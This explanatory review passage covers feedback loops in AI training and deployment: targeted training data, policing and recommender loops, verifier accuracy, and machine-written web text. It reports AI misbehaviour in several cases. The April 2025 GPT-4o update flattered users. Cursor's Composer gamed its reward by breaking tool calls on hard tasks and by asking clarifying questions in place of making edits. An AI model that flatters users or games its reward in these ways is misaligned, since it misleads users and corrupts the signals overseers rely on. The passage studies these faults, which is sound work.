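A wrong answer to a tax question may come from choosing the wrong rule or from an arithmetic mistake. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds its skill tree from grading criteria instead of whole questions. It uses 1,161 finance and law questions with 20,443 criteria, such as whether the answer cites the controlling statute. A judge model marks each criterion as passed or failed. The method then picks the skills with the lowest pass rates, at any level of the tree, as long as each skill covers more than 30 criteria.

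For each weak skill, a language model wrote 40 new prompts, and a teacher model wrote the answers. The researchers compared this method with EvalTree and with using prompts based on randomly chosen questions from the same field. Each method was limited to 1,000 examples for one round of training. The table gives average accuracy on six other tests in finance and seven in law.

| Model | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Law: random | Law: EvalTree | Law: CRAFT |
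|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT beat random data in all eight comparisons, by 3.1 points on average. EvalTree beat random data by only 0.7 points on average and did worse in three comparisons, so its success on MATH did not carry over well to these fields. CRAFT still did worse than random data on some individual tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 10.3 points higher with CRAFT than with random data on judging the sentiment of financial texts, but 12.3 points lower on questions about tables and reports.

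Gupta and colleagues credit the gain over random data to the combination of the tree and the targeting of weak skills. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with random or strong skills picked from the same tree. Without that control, the gain could come from detailed skill descriptions producing better training prompts, whether or not the model is weak at those skills.

The researchers also tested taking the weakest skills from one fixed level of the tree. Llama-3.1-8B then averaged 43.6 or 40.1 in law, depending on the level, both below its score with random data. Targeting weaknesses at the wrong level of detail can therefore be worse than choosing data at random.

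The paper gives no scores for the models before this training, so it doesn't show whether CRAFT improved them or harmed them less than random data did. The *NeoHorse-1* comparison with public data showed that this difference matters. The reported error margins cover only repeated answers from the same trained model, not repeated training runs.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe SAI-DPO, a method that comes closer to having a model learn from its own results. It draws on 400,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each of eight rounds, the model makes eight attempts at each problem in a small sample, and the results determine which topics it trains on next. For each chosen problem, a program finds one correct and one incorrect answer among the model's attempts, and these form a pair for direct preference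 optimisation.

The method defines errors in an unusual way. It sets aside problems that the model always or never solves, and counts the harder half of the rest. If topic $i$ has $|C_i|$ of the $N$ problems and $e_i$ such errors in the sample, the weight of each problem in the topic is

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{|C_i|}\cdot\frac{|C_i|}{N}\,(e_i+1) \propto e_i+1.$$

The weight thus depends on the number of errors, not their rate, so it favours large topics. Rao and colleagues do this intentionally to keep performance high on frequent topics.

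The rule can also neglect the topics where a model is weakest. Suppose the sample contains 100 problems from each of two topics. In the first, the model always solves 50, sometimes solves 40 and never solves 10. In the second, it always solves 5, sometimes solves 10 and never solves 85. If half of the sometimes-solved problems in each topic count as errors, the weights are 21 and 6. The method selects the problems with the highest weights first, so it takes none from the second topic until it has used all those from the first.

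Excluding unsolved problems makes sense when the model has no correct answer to learn from, but the method then targets problems at the edge of the model's ability instead of its worst failures.

The comparison method, IDPO, also ran for eight rounds but chose its problems at random. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics tests over three runs.

| Model | Before training | Random problems | SAI-DPO |
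|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 | 26.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.4 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned first | 53.1 | 55.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 58.4 | 59.2 |

Selection added between 0.8 and 1.8 points, more than the reported variation between runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it also needed fewer training examples, about 48,000 instead of 67,000. The gains were concentrated in competition problems. For the model that was fine-tuned first, one small competition set accounted for about two thirds of the average gain. SAI-DPO changes the difficulty of the problems as well as the topics, so these averages do not show how much the topic weights contributed.

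All eight tests cover mathematics and score only the final answer. Each round applies preference training to the model from the previous round, the setup in which Roe and colleagues saw planted traits grow. The answer check could favour any habit that happens to accompany correct answers, and these scores would not reveal it.

### Who supplied the missing answers

| Trial | Source of the added answers | Rounds | Gain over untargeted data | Tests outside the target |
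|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Rule-based program | Five, with about three in the comparison of quotas | 6.0 points | Ordinary driving and an earlier skill |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | One | 2.5 times the gain on MATH | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | Teacher model | One | 3.1 points on average | None outside finance and law |
| Rao and colleagues | The model itself, checked against known answers | Eight | 0.8 to 1.8 points | None outside mathematics |

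Only SAI-DPO tests allocation on answers the model wrote itself. The other three trials show that targeted teaching can work when the correct answer is known independently of the model. Xiaomi-GUI-0 (2026), an agent that operates software through its graphical interface, finds its failures in production logs, as a data flywheel would, but people or a teacher model correct those failures. *From Blind Spots to Gains* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Diagnostic-driven Progressive Evolution to extend repeated diagnosis and training to models that handle images as well as text. CoBA-RL (2026) allocates attempts instead of examples, which can turn up a larger number of rare successes but does not supply a solution the model cannot find.

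The source of the answers matters most in the weakest slice. In the driving example with failure rates of 80%, 50%, 30% and 2%, the program can demonstrate all 194 of the hardest events on request. A model that had to learn from its own successes would need about 970 attempts to collect as many, because it fails 80% of the time on those events. None of these trials measured whether the model's range of methods narrowed over the rounds or whether it treated groups of people differently.

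## What deployed systems show

Deployed systems can show what happens when a feedback loop involves real users. They are more realistic than laboratory experiments, but their results are harder to interpret because companies usually change several things at once and rarely keep an unchanged system for comparison.

### Systems that choose what they observe

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Some of these records come from residents' reports. Others exist only because an officer was there to discover the incident, so they depend on where the software sent officers.

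*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains balls for two areas. The mix of balls represents the system's estimate of where crime happens. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If they discover a crime, they add another ball for that area.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball for each. A's long-run share of patrols is then equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so in a fifth of cases one area ends up with more than 90%.

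A small difference in crime rates makes the outcome more extreme. If the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls and the crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the next new ball belongs to A with probability

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}.$$

If area A has a crime rate of 10% and area B has a rate of 11%, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give A about 48% of them. Instead, A's share falls towards zero.

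Residents' reports reduce this effect because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let $w$ be the weight of reports in the data, and let $\lambda^*$ be A's true share of crime. If reports and discoveries both reflect the true crime rates, A's long-run share of patrols is

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{2}-\sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2-\lambda^*\kappa}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{w(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}{(1-w)(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}.$$

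For the rates of 10% and 11%, this gives the following shares.

| Weight of residents' reports | Patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

Even a modest amount of outside information prevents most of the runaway effect here, but some distortion remains as long as discovered incidents have any weight. With crime rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, A receives 27% of the patrols instead of 33%. Ensign and colleagues also show that adjusting the incident data before the software uses them can remove the effect in their model.

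These results are mathematical, but the paper also cites evidence closer to practice from Lum and Isaac (2016), who applied the commercial program PredPol to historical crime records from Oakland. PredPol treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate of further incidents nearby. Lum and Isaac estimated the true pattern of drug use from public health data, then simulated police following the program and adding the crimes they discovered to its records. The predictions moved far from the estimated pattern, and the simulated police kept returning to the same neighbourhoods. Because the study used real records but simulated the policing, it doesn't show what police did in Oakland.

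Recommender systems have the same gap in their records, because people can click only on what the system shows them. Suppose 20% of the people who see each of two films click on it, but the system shows the first to 90 people and the second to 10. The log contains 18 clicks for the first film and two for the second. A system that ranks films by clicks will keep promoting the first, although people like both equally.

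Evidence is mixed on whether real recommender systems narrow or polarise people's views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised trials, observational studies and simulations in which recommendations had these effects, but also studies with opposing results and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion.

Capability-guided allocation has an advantage over the policing loop. In the urn model, patrols don't reduce crime, so more patrols lead to more recorded incidents, which bring still more patrols. Extra training on a weak slice, by contrast, should reduce its failures and therefore its share of the next mixture. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this kind of loop self-negating. Their example is a hospital that predicts which patients will return and prevents some of those returns through follow-up care.

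The advantage disappears if developers count failures in the logs instead of testing each slice separately, because users who have given up no longer produce failures to log, and their slice then appears to need less data. Fybish and Susnjak call this a sampling feedback loop and note that in extreme cases a population can vanish from the training data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval is another source of feedback that a company can easily misread. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

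OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals with different weights. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and included newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

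A simplified example shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. The honest answer scores higher overall as long as user ratings have less than about 57% of the weight. If their weight starts at 45% and two changes each add 10 percentage points, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both.

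OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. That test used thumbs ratings as one measure, so it could easily share the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

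The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before future releases.

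The episode supports the prediction that selection by user approval can favour flattery, even in a model that a large company tests before release. It is much weaker evidence about training on self-generated text, because the fault appeared in a single update and OpenAI's early assessment was that it came from how the company scored answers, not from the model repeatedly imitating its earlier answers. OpenAI's accounts include no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no results for a version trained without the user ratings.

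### A verbal habit across several models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a smaller fault through several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The models were using these creatures in metaphors, a pattern that became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced most of the mentions of goblins to an optional personality called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses averaged. Its instructions asked for playful language but did not mention goblins.

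The reward used to train the Nerdy personality explained the preference for the words "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without those words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score the answers with them higher. The reward had unintentionally acted as a verifier biased toward those words.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training the words became more common by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. This resembles the laboratory finding that training on one narrow behaviour can change a model's behaviour elsewhere.

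OpenAI also describes a possible loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in the model's answers, developers include some of those answers in the supervised fine-tuning data, and the next model learns to imitate them. The company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins or gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

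GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. Reused answers could explain the increase, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. Training the same model with and without the reused examples would be a clear test, but OpenAI does not report one. The experiments by Roe and colleagues suggest that the reward may have strengthened the habit and imitation may have passed it on.

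Users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar, which led OpenAI to examine its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins and other creatures asked colleagues to include them in the examination. No drop in a test score had revealed the habit, and a deficiency profile based on task success would probably have missed it too, because an answer can mention a goblin and still be correct. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress them for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool.

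### Retraining every few hours

Cursor runs a much faster loop, with cycles of about five hours, for Composer, the model in its programming tool. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, which reinforcement learning uses to adjust the model. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if its performance has not significantly worsened.

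Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version in training, as in on-policy distillation. Jackson and colleagues explain this choice by saying that training on older versions' data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps users.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These results suggest that training on live use can improve a product, though its developer gives no margins of error. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of usefulness than a thumbs-up, but users may keep a faulty edit because they haven't noticed the mistake.

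The company also reports two faults that the loop itself produced. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure costs 1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success earns an average of

$$0.3\times 1-0.7\times 1=-0.4.$$

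A discarded attempt costs nothing, so the model did better by breaking the call. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Because of the second fault, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The company noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

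Both faults began with missing data. In reinforcement learning, a rule that discards invalid records can make an invalid record more attractive than an honest failure. The same rule may seem harmless in supervised fine-tuning, because the model doesn't imitate the discarded records. A company that switches between these methods therefore has to review its filters as well as its rewards.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, and that each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. This is convincing for broken tool calls and missing edits, which interrupt the user's work, but less so for flattery, which users may reward, or for a security flaw that nobody finds for months. The argument depends on the reward measuring what users want, and the GPT-4o update showed that immediate approval can fail to do so.

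Neither company's account includes a controlled comparison over several generations. OpenAI tracks a few words across successive models that also differ in other ways. Cursor charts Composer's training score and editing rate over time, but does not report whether the model's solutions became less varied or whether it served some programmers worse than others. A loop that runs every five hours could complete more than 140 generations in a month. A useful comparison would start two series from the same model, train only one on its own records, and regularly test both on rare tasks.

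### Variety in users' messages

A feedback loop can also narrow what people ask for. Qiu and colleagues propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn the reinforced beliefs from new conversations. They call it lock-in when one set of beliefs dominates and alternatives fade.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI combines the users' opinions and reports the result. Each user treats this result as independent evidence, even though it already includes that user's opinion, and so counts the same evidence twice. If the AI gives each user's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$ and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of $\lambda_2$, the group settles on a false value whenever

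$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, so a large number of users alone does not guarantee it. Fact-checking and other independent information could also prevent lock-in.

The researchers then simulated the process with 100 artificial users and a central authority, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano. On each of four controversial topics, the users' opinions converged near one extreme. Because one model played everyone, its own tendencies may have contributed to this agreement.

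The evidence from real conversations comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and GPT models on a website that provided access to ChatGPT. About 5.4 million concepts were extracted from these conversations and arranged in a tree $\mathcal{T}$, with related concepts on nearby branches. Most of the tests focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

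Their main measure is lineage diversity. For two concepts $u$ and $v$ from users' messages, let $|\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|$ be the size of the smallest branch that contains both. Diversity is then

$$D=\frac{\log|\mathcal{T}|-\log \mathbb{E}\left[|\mathcal{T}|/|\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|\right]}{\log|\mathcal{T}|}.$$

In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, and 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts.

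This measure is very sensitive to repetition. If 99% of pairs are completely unrelated and 1% are identical, $D$ drops from 1 to about 0.33. A few people who send the same request many times could therefore lower $D$ considerably. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that had the same openings as many others, since most of these probably came from automated programs, but less obvious repetition could remain.

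To look for an effect of model updates, they used a regression kink design. It tests whether a trend changes slope at a particular date. In simplified form, with an update at time $t_0$, the trend is

$$D_t=a+bt+c\max(0,t-t_0),$$

and a negative $c$ means that diversity began to rise more slowly or fall faster after the update. The argument is that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend at $t_0$ suggests that the update caused it.

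The trend in the main measure bent downwards at all three updates the data covered. Results for the first GPT-3.5 update and the GPT-4 update were fairly consistent across other measures. For the later GPT-3.5 update, four of the six measures showed no statistically significant fall. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found a negative effect on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

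The trends over the whole period were less consistent. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell across conversations with GPT-4 but rose across those with GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that users may sometimes explore more widely as they learn what a model can do.

A sudden change after a model update doesn't show that training on users' messages caused it. The new version may have been better at certain tasks and attracted more requests for them, even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations, though Qiu and colleagues assume that these conversations resemble ChatGPT use in general. They call their findings early-stage evidence and recommend randomised trials.

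If the effect is real, it would weaken a data flywheel by narrowing the outside information that users' requests add to the logs. A company could give more weight to the unusual requests that remain, but this would not recover the questions people have stopped asking.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Machine-written web pages create a broader and less direct feedback loop than a company's own logs. Estimates of how common these pages are vary widely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 32.8% for August, among pages written only in English.

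Both studies sample Common Crawl and use the detector Open Pangram. The Pew figure is the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also use a second detector for English and correct for errors. If a detector flags a fraction $f$ of all pages, including a fraction $e$ of human-written ones, and catches a fraction $s$ of AI-written ones, the true AI share is

$$\frac{f-e}{s-e}.$$

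Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its false-positive rate $e$ is roughly 0.01. For a flagged share of 10% to imply a true share of 32.8%, $s$ would have to be about 0.28, meaning the detector misses more than 70% of AI-written pages. Error correction alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap. The studies also select pages differently and may use different thresholds to separate light from substantial AI editing.

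The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center says in its methodology that these are not a random sample of the web. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive instead. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, they estimate that about 35% of newly published English-language websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

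Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-written sites scored 33% higher than other sites on similarity in meaning to one another, and about twice as high on positive sentiment. In months with more AI text, sites overall were also more similar and more positive. They found no statistically significant decline in factual accuracy or in the variety of writing styles.

The lack of a significant decline is limited reassurance. The study covers 33 months, and with so few data points a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant at the usual level. The correlation between AI text and similarity of style was 0.24, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. AI text, similarity and positivity all increased over the same period, and something else may have contributed to the increases.

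Dolezal and colleagues expect web text to affect pretraining more than post-training, because developers usually create new data for post-training or collect it from software environments. They leave open whether harm requires a model to learn from its own family's text or can also arise when it learns from text by many different models. The goblins show that post-training data can contain output from a developer's own models even if none of it comes from the web.

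### Low-resource languages and rising averages

*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that model collapse threatens speakers of low-resource languages most. These languages have little training text, so a given amount of generated text has a much greater effect. For example, 500,000 generated pages make up a third of the collection when added to a million human-written pages, but about 0.05% when added to a billion.

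Other parts of the process could make this worse. Detection software may mistake text in unusual dialects for machine output and remove it. Models often rely on patterns learned from larger languages to handle smaller ones, so further training may damage performance in the smaller languages first. Communities with little money may have to use synthetic text because collecting and checking real text is expensive. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that in one theoretical model, cutting the loss tenfold takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic.

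These are reasons to expect harm, but they don't measure it. Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on pages without English (17.0%) than on English-only pages (32.8%). They grouped all non-English languages together, so the figures for German and Spanish could hide a much higher share in a language with few pages. Synthetic text may also help when real examples are scarce, as it did in the small-data experiments by Kazdan and colleagues. A useful test would follow individual languages through several model generations, with fluent speakers checking the results.

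Leading AI models have continued to improve on standard tests while machine-written text has spread. This is strong evidence against a general breakdown in their abilities. But as in the earlier example of benefit claims, an average can improve while results for a small group get worse. If 2% of a test's questions are in Swahili, a model can answer all of them wrong and still score as high as 98%.

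Jarvis and colleagues similarly warn that models may become narrow instead of incoherent. New models also differ from old ones in size, training methods and human data, all of which can raise scores enough to hide damage caused by synthetic text. A Swahili speaker therefore cannot tell from a higher overall score whether the new model is better than the old one.

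## Tests of safeguards: outside checks, fresh data and restarts

TokenRhythm, whose router produced the logs for *NeoHorse-1*, claims that its data flywheel does not poison itself. *Agentic Routing* bases this claim on separating actions from labels. Suppose the router sends a hard spreadsheet repair to a cheap model and the repair fails. The log records the router's choice as the action, and the failure and its cost as the label. A new router trained to copy old choices would repeat the mistake, but one trained on outcomes would learn from the same record that the cheap model is a poor choice for such repairs.

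### The five requirements

*Agentic Routing* names five conditions for learning reliably from such logs. The first is coverage, which means the logs must show different models working on comparable tasks. TokenRhythm proposes trying other models when the router is uncertain and rerunning a sample of old tasks with different ones.

Developers must also control for selection bias, because the old router chose which model received each task. The proposed remedy is to log the probability of each choice and weight the results accordingly.

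Labels also have to vary, because if every model succeeds on a task, or every model fails, the records give no reason to prefer one model over another. TokenRhythm relies on a strong and diverse set of models to produce both successes and failures.

Credit assignment means tracing a final result back to the decision that caused it. If a cheap model deletes a column early on and a stronger model later fails to balance the accounts because of it, a score based only on the outcome would count against the stronger model. The logs therefore record the whole trajectory, the intermediate checks and changes in cost.

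Finally, the verifier must be robust, because the argument assumes that its verdicts are mostly right. TokenRhythm proposes combining several signals and auditing the groups of records where an error would matter most.

These are design proposals. The report's experiments measure the cost and quality of routers on benchmarks, but not how a router changes over several generations. TokenRhythm also plans to release a new router only if it lowers cost at equal task reward or raises reward within a fixed budget, and otherwise to return to the old one. This rule would catch a router that gets worse on measured tasks, but not one whose mistakes the verifier accepts.

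The argument covers learning from outcomes but not imitation. TokenRhythm uses its logs for both, since *NeoHorse-1* trains its models to imitate recorded answers. In imitation, the environment's check only determines whether an answer enters the training set. If a 300-token answer passes, the next model learns all 300 tokens, including the tone, the method and any undetected errors.

*NeoHorse-1* uses on-policy distillation after imitation, which adds outside feedback from a teacher model but also moves the student towards the teacher's tendencies. *Agentic Routing* avoids one source of bias by keeping cost and delay out of the model's reward. A model rewarded for low cost might learn to be brief instead of efficient.

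### Correcting for what the old router chose

A hypothetical log illustrates why the old router's choices matter. The router sent most easy tasks to a cheap model and split hard tasks evenly between the cheap model and a strong one.

| Tasks | Strong model: successes / attempts | Cheap model: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 48 / 50 | 836 / 950 |
| 200 hard | 60 / 100 | 20 / 100 |
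| All | 108 / 150 (72%) | 856 / 1,050 (82%) |

The cheap model looks better overall, although the strong one did better on both kinds of task. The strong model's average is low because two thirds of its tasks were hard.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the probability that the old router would make that choice. For $n$ tasks, the estimated success rate of model $m$ is

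$$\hat V(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,m_i=m}\frac{y_i}{e_i(m)},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $e_i(m)$ is the probability of choosing $m$ for task $i$. The router tried the strong model on 5% of the easy tasks, so each of those records gets a weight of 20. Each of its records on hard tasks gets a weight of 2. The estimate for the strong model is then $(48\times20+60\times2)/1{,}200$, or 90%. The same calculation gives the cheap model about 77%.

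Large weights make the estimate less precise. One more failure among the strong model's 50 easy tasks would lower its estimate by 1.7 percentage points, ten times as much as one more failure on a hard task. If the router had never sent the strong model any easy tasks, no formula could recover the missing results.

*Agentic Routing* also mentions doubly robust estimation, which starts from a prediction $\hat r_i(m)$ of each model's success and corrects it with the observed results:

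$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\hat r_i(m)+\frac{\mathbb{1}[m_i=m]}{e_i(m)}\bigl(y_i-\hat r_i(m)\bigr)\right].$$

This estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct, as long as the router tries $m$ on every kind of task. For a model that the router never tried, the correction disappears and only the prediction remains. The router's basic rule picks the candidate with the best score, so all the others have a probability of zero. The method therefore needs deliberate exploration. The log also has to record the probability of the final choice, after any operating rule has overridden the router.

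Weighting can correct a comparison between models, but it cannot supply a repair method that none of them used or represent people who have stopped sending requests. Cui (2026) warns in the statistics textbook *The Statistical Compass* that a deployment may change the system it was meant to measure.

### How accurate a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how many mistakes a verifier can make before filtering stops helping. In their model, a generator labels examples and gets a fraction $p$ wrong. The verifier keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the correct labels and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. Correct labels then outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means that the error rate has to stay below

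$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

With unlimited data, the paper's simple classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below a breakdown point, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the share is above it. Without a filter, the breakdown point is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%.

They tested this on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It estimated the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, which are characteristic numbers that a computer can check exactly. The model's single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%, so its probabilities were a poor guide to which candidates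 were correct.

A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original, which had learned from 200,000 true examples. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the original. Retraining began to help once $p_\star$ reached about 65%, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and 54% of the wrong ones. In theory, this threshold would equal the model's error rate, about 80%, so a weaker verifier was enough in the experiment. This may be because the model still learned something from answers just outside the 1% tolerance.

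A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In one test, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and kept those to which Llama 3 assigned the highest probability. This worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Selecting by Llama 2's own probabilities worked better, and selecting by similarity to human summaries worked best. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend estimating $p_\star$ before training. A company could do this by manually checking which answers its verifier keeps.

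The breakdown point matters especially for capability-guided allocation, because a verifier with fixed keep rates supplies its worst data where the model is weakest. In the earlier example of slice C, suppose that the model truly solves 70% of the easier half and 10% of the harder half. The verifier with keep rates of 90% and 30% accepts the following share of wrong answers in each half:

$$\frac{0.3\times0.3}{0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.3}=12.5\%, \qquad \frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.3}=75\%.$$

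A model that reproduced the accepted answers would still improve from 10% to 25% correct on the harder half. But an allocation rule that gave those examples more weight would also increase the number of wrong answers in the training mixture. Developers therefore need to estimate the verifier's errors separately for each weak slice.

### Random errors and blind spots

In reinforcement learning, a verifier's random errors partly cancel. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with GRPO, which compares a group of several answers to the same problem. They reversed every test result in a random share $p$ of these groups, so that correct programs looked wrong and vice versa.

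The average score without errors was 0.890. It fell by less than one percentage point with up to 20% of groups reversed, and by 2.0 points with 30%. From 40% on, it dropped substantially. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of its weights $A$, so the average weights are

$$\mathbb{E}[A']=(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A.$$

With 20% of groups reversed, the average signal keeps 60% of its strength and still favours the correct programs. The experiment does not establish a safe limit, because the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points on the 90 validation problems, given the statistical uncertainty.

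The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that judged whether each test would pass. The model being trained scored 0.487 before training. Its best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion. The researchers did only one training run with each judge, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates. Still, the results suggest that tolerance for random errors is weak evidence of tolerance for a particular judge's errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, whereas a judge may make the same mistake every time.

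*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether learning collapses once a verifier's errors exceed some level. It describes the verifier by two rates, the share of wrong answers it rewards and the share of correct answers it fails to reward. If these rates are $a$ and $b$, a wrong answer receives an average reward of $a$ and a correct one receives $1-b$, so the reward favours correct answers as long as $a+b<1$ and the errors are spread evenly across all answers.

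A second verifier can recover some wrongly rejected answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, while language-model judges give too much credit to wrong ones. It tests a setup where a rule-based checker grades every answer and a small language model reviews only the rejections.

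In the earlier example of an overly strict test, 60 of 100 answers are correct, but the test accepts only 40 of these and none of the wrong ones. Suppose a judge would accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it reviews the 60 rejections, it restores 18 correct answers but also lets in 8 wrong ones, leaving 58 correct and 8 wrong. If the judge replaced the test, it would accept only 54 correct answers and the same 8 wrong ones. Reviewing rejections would not catch a wrong answer that the first check had accepted.

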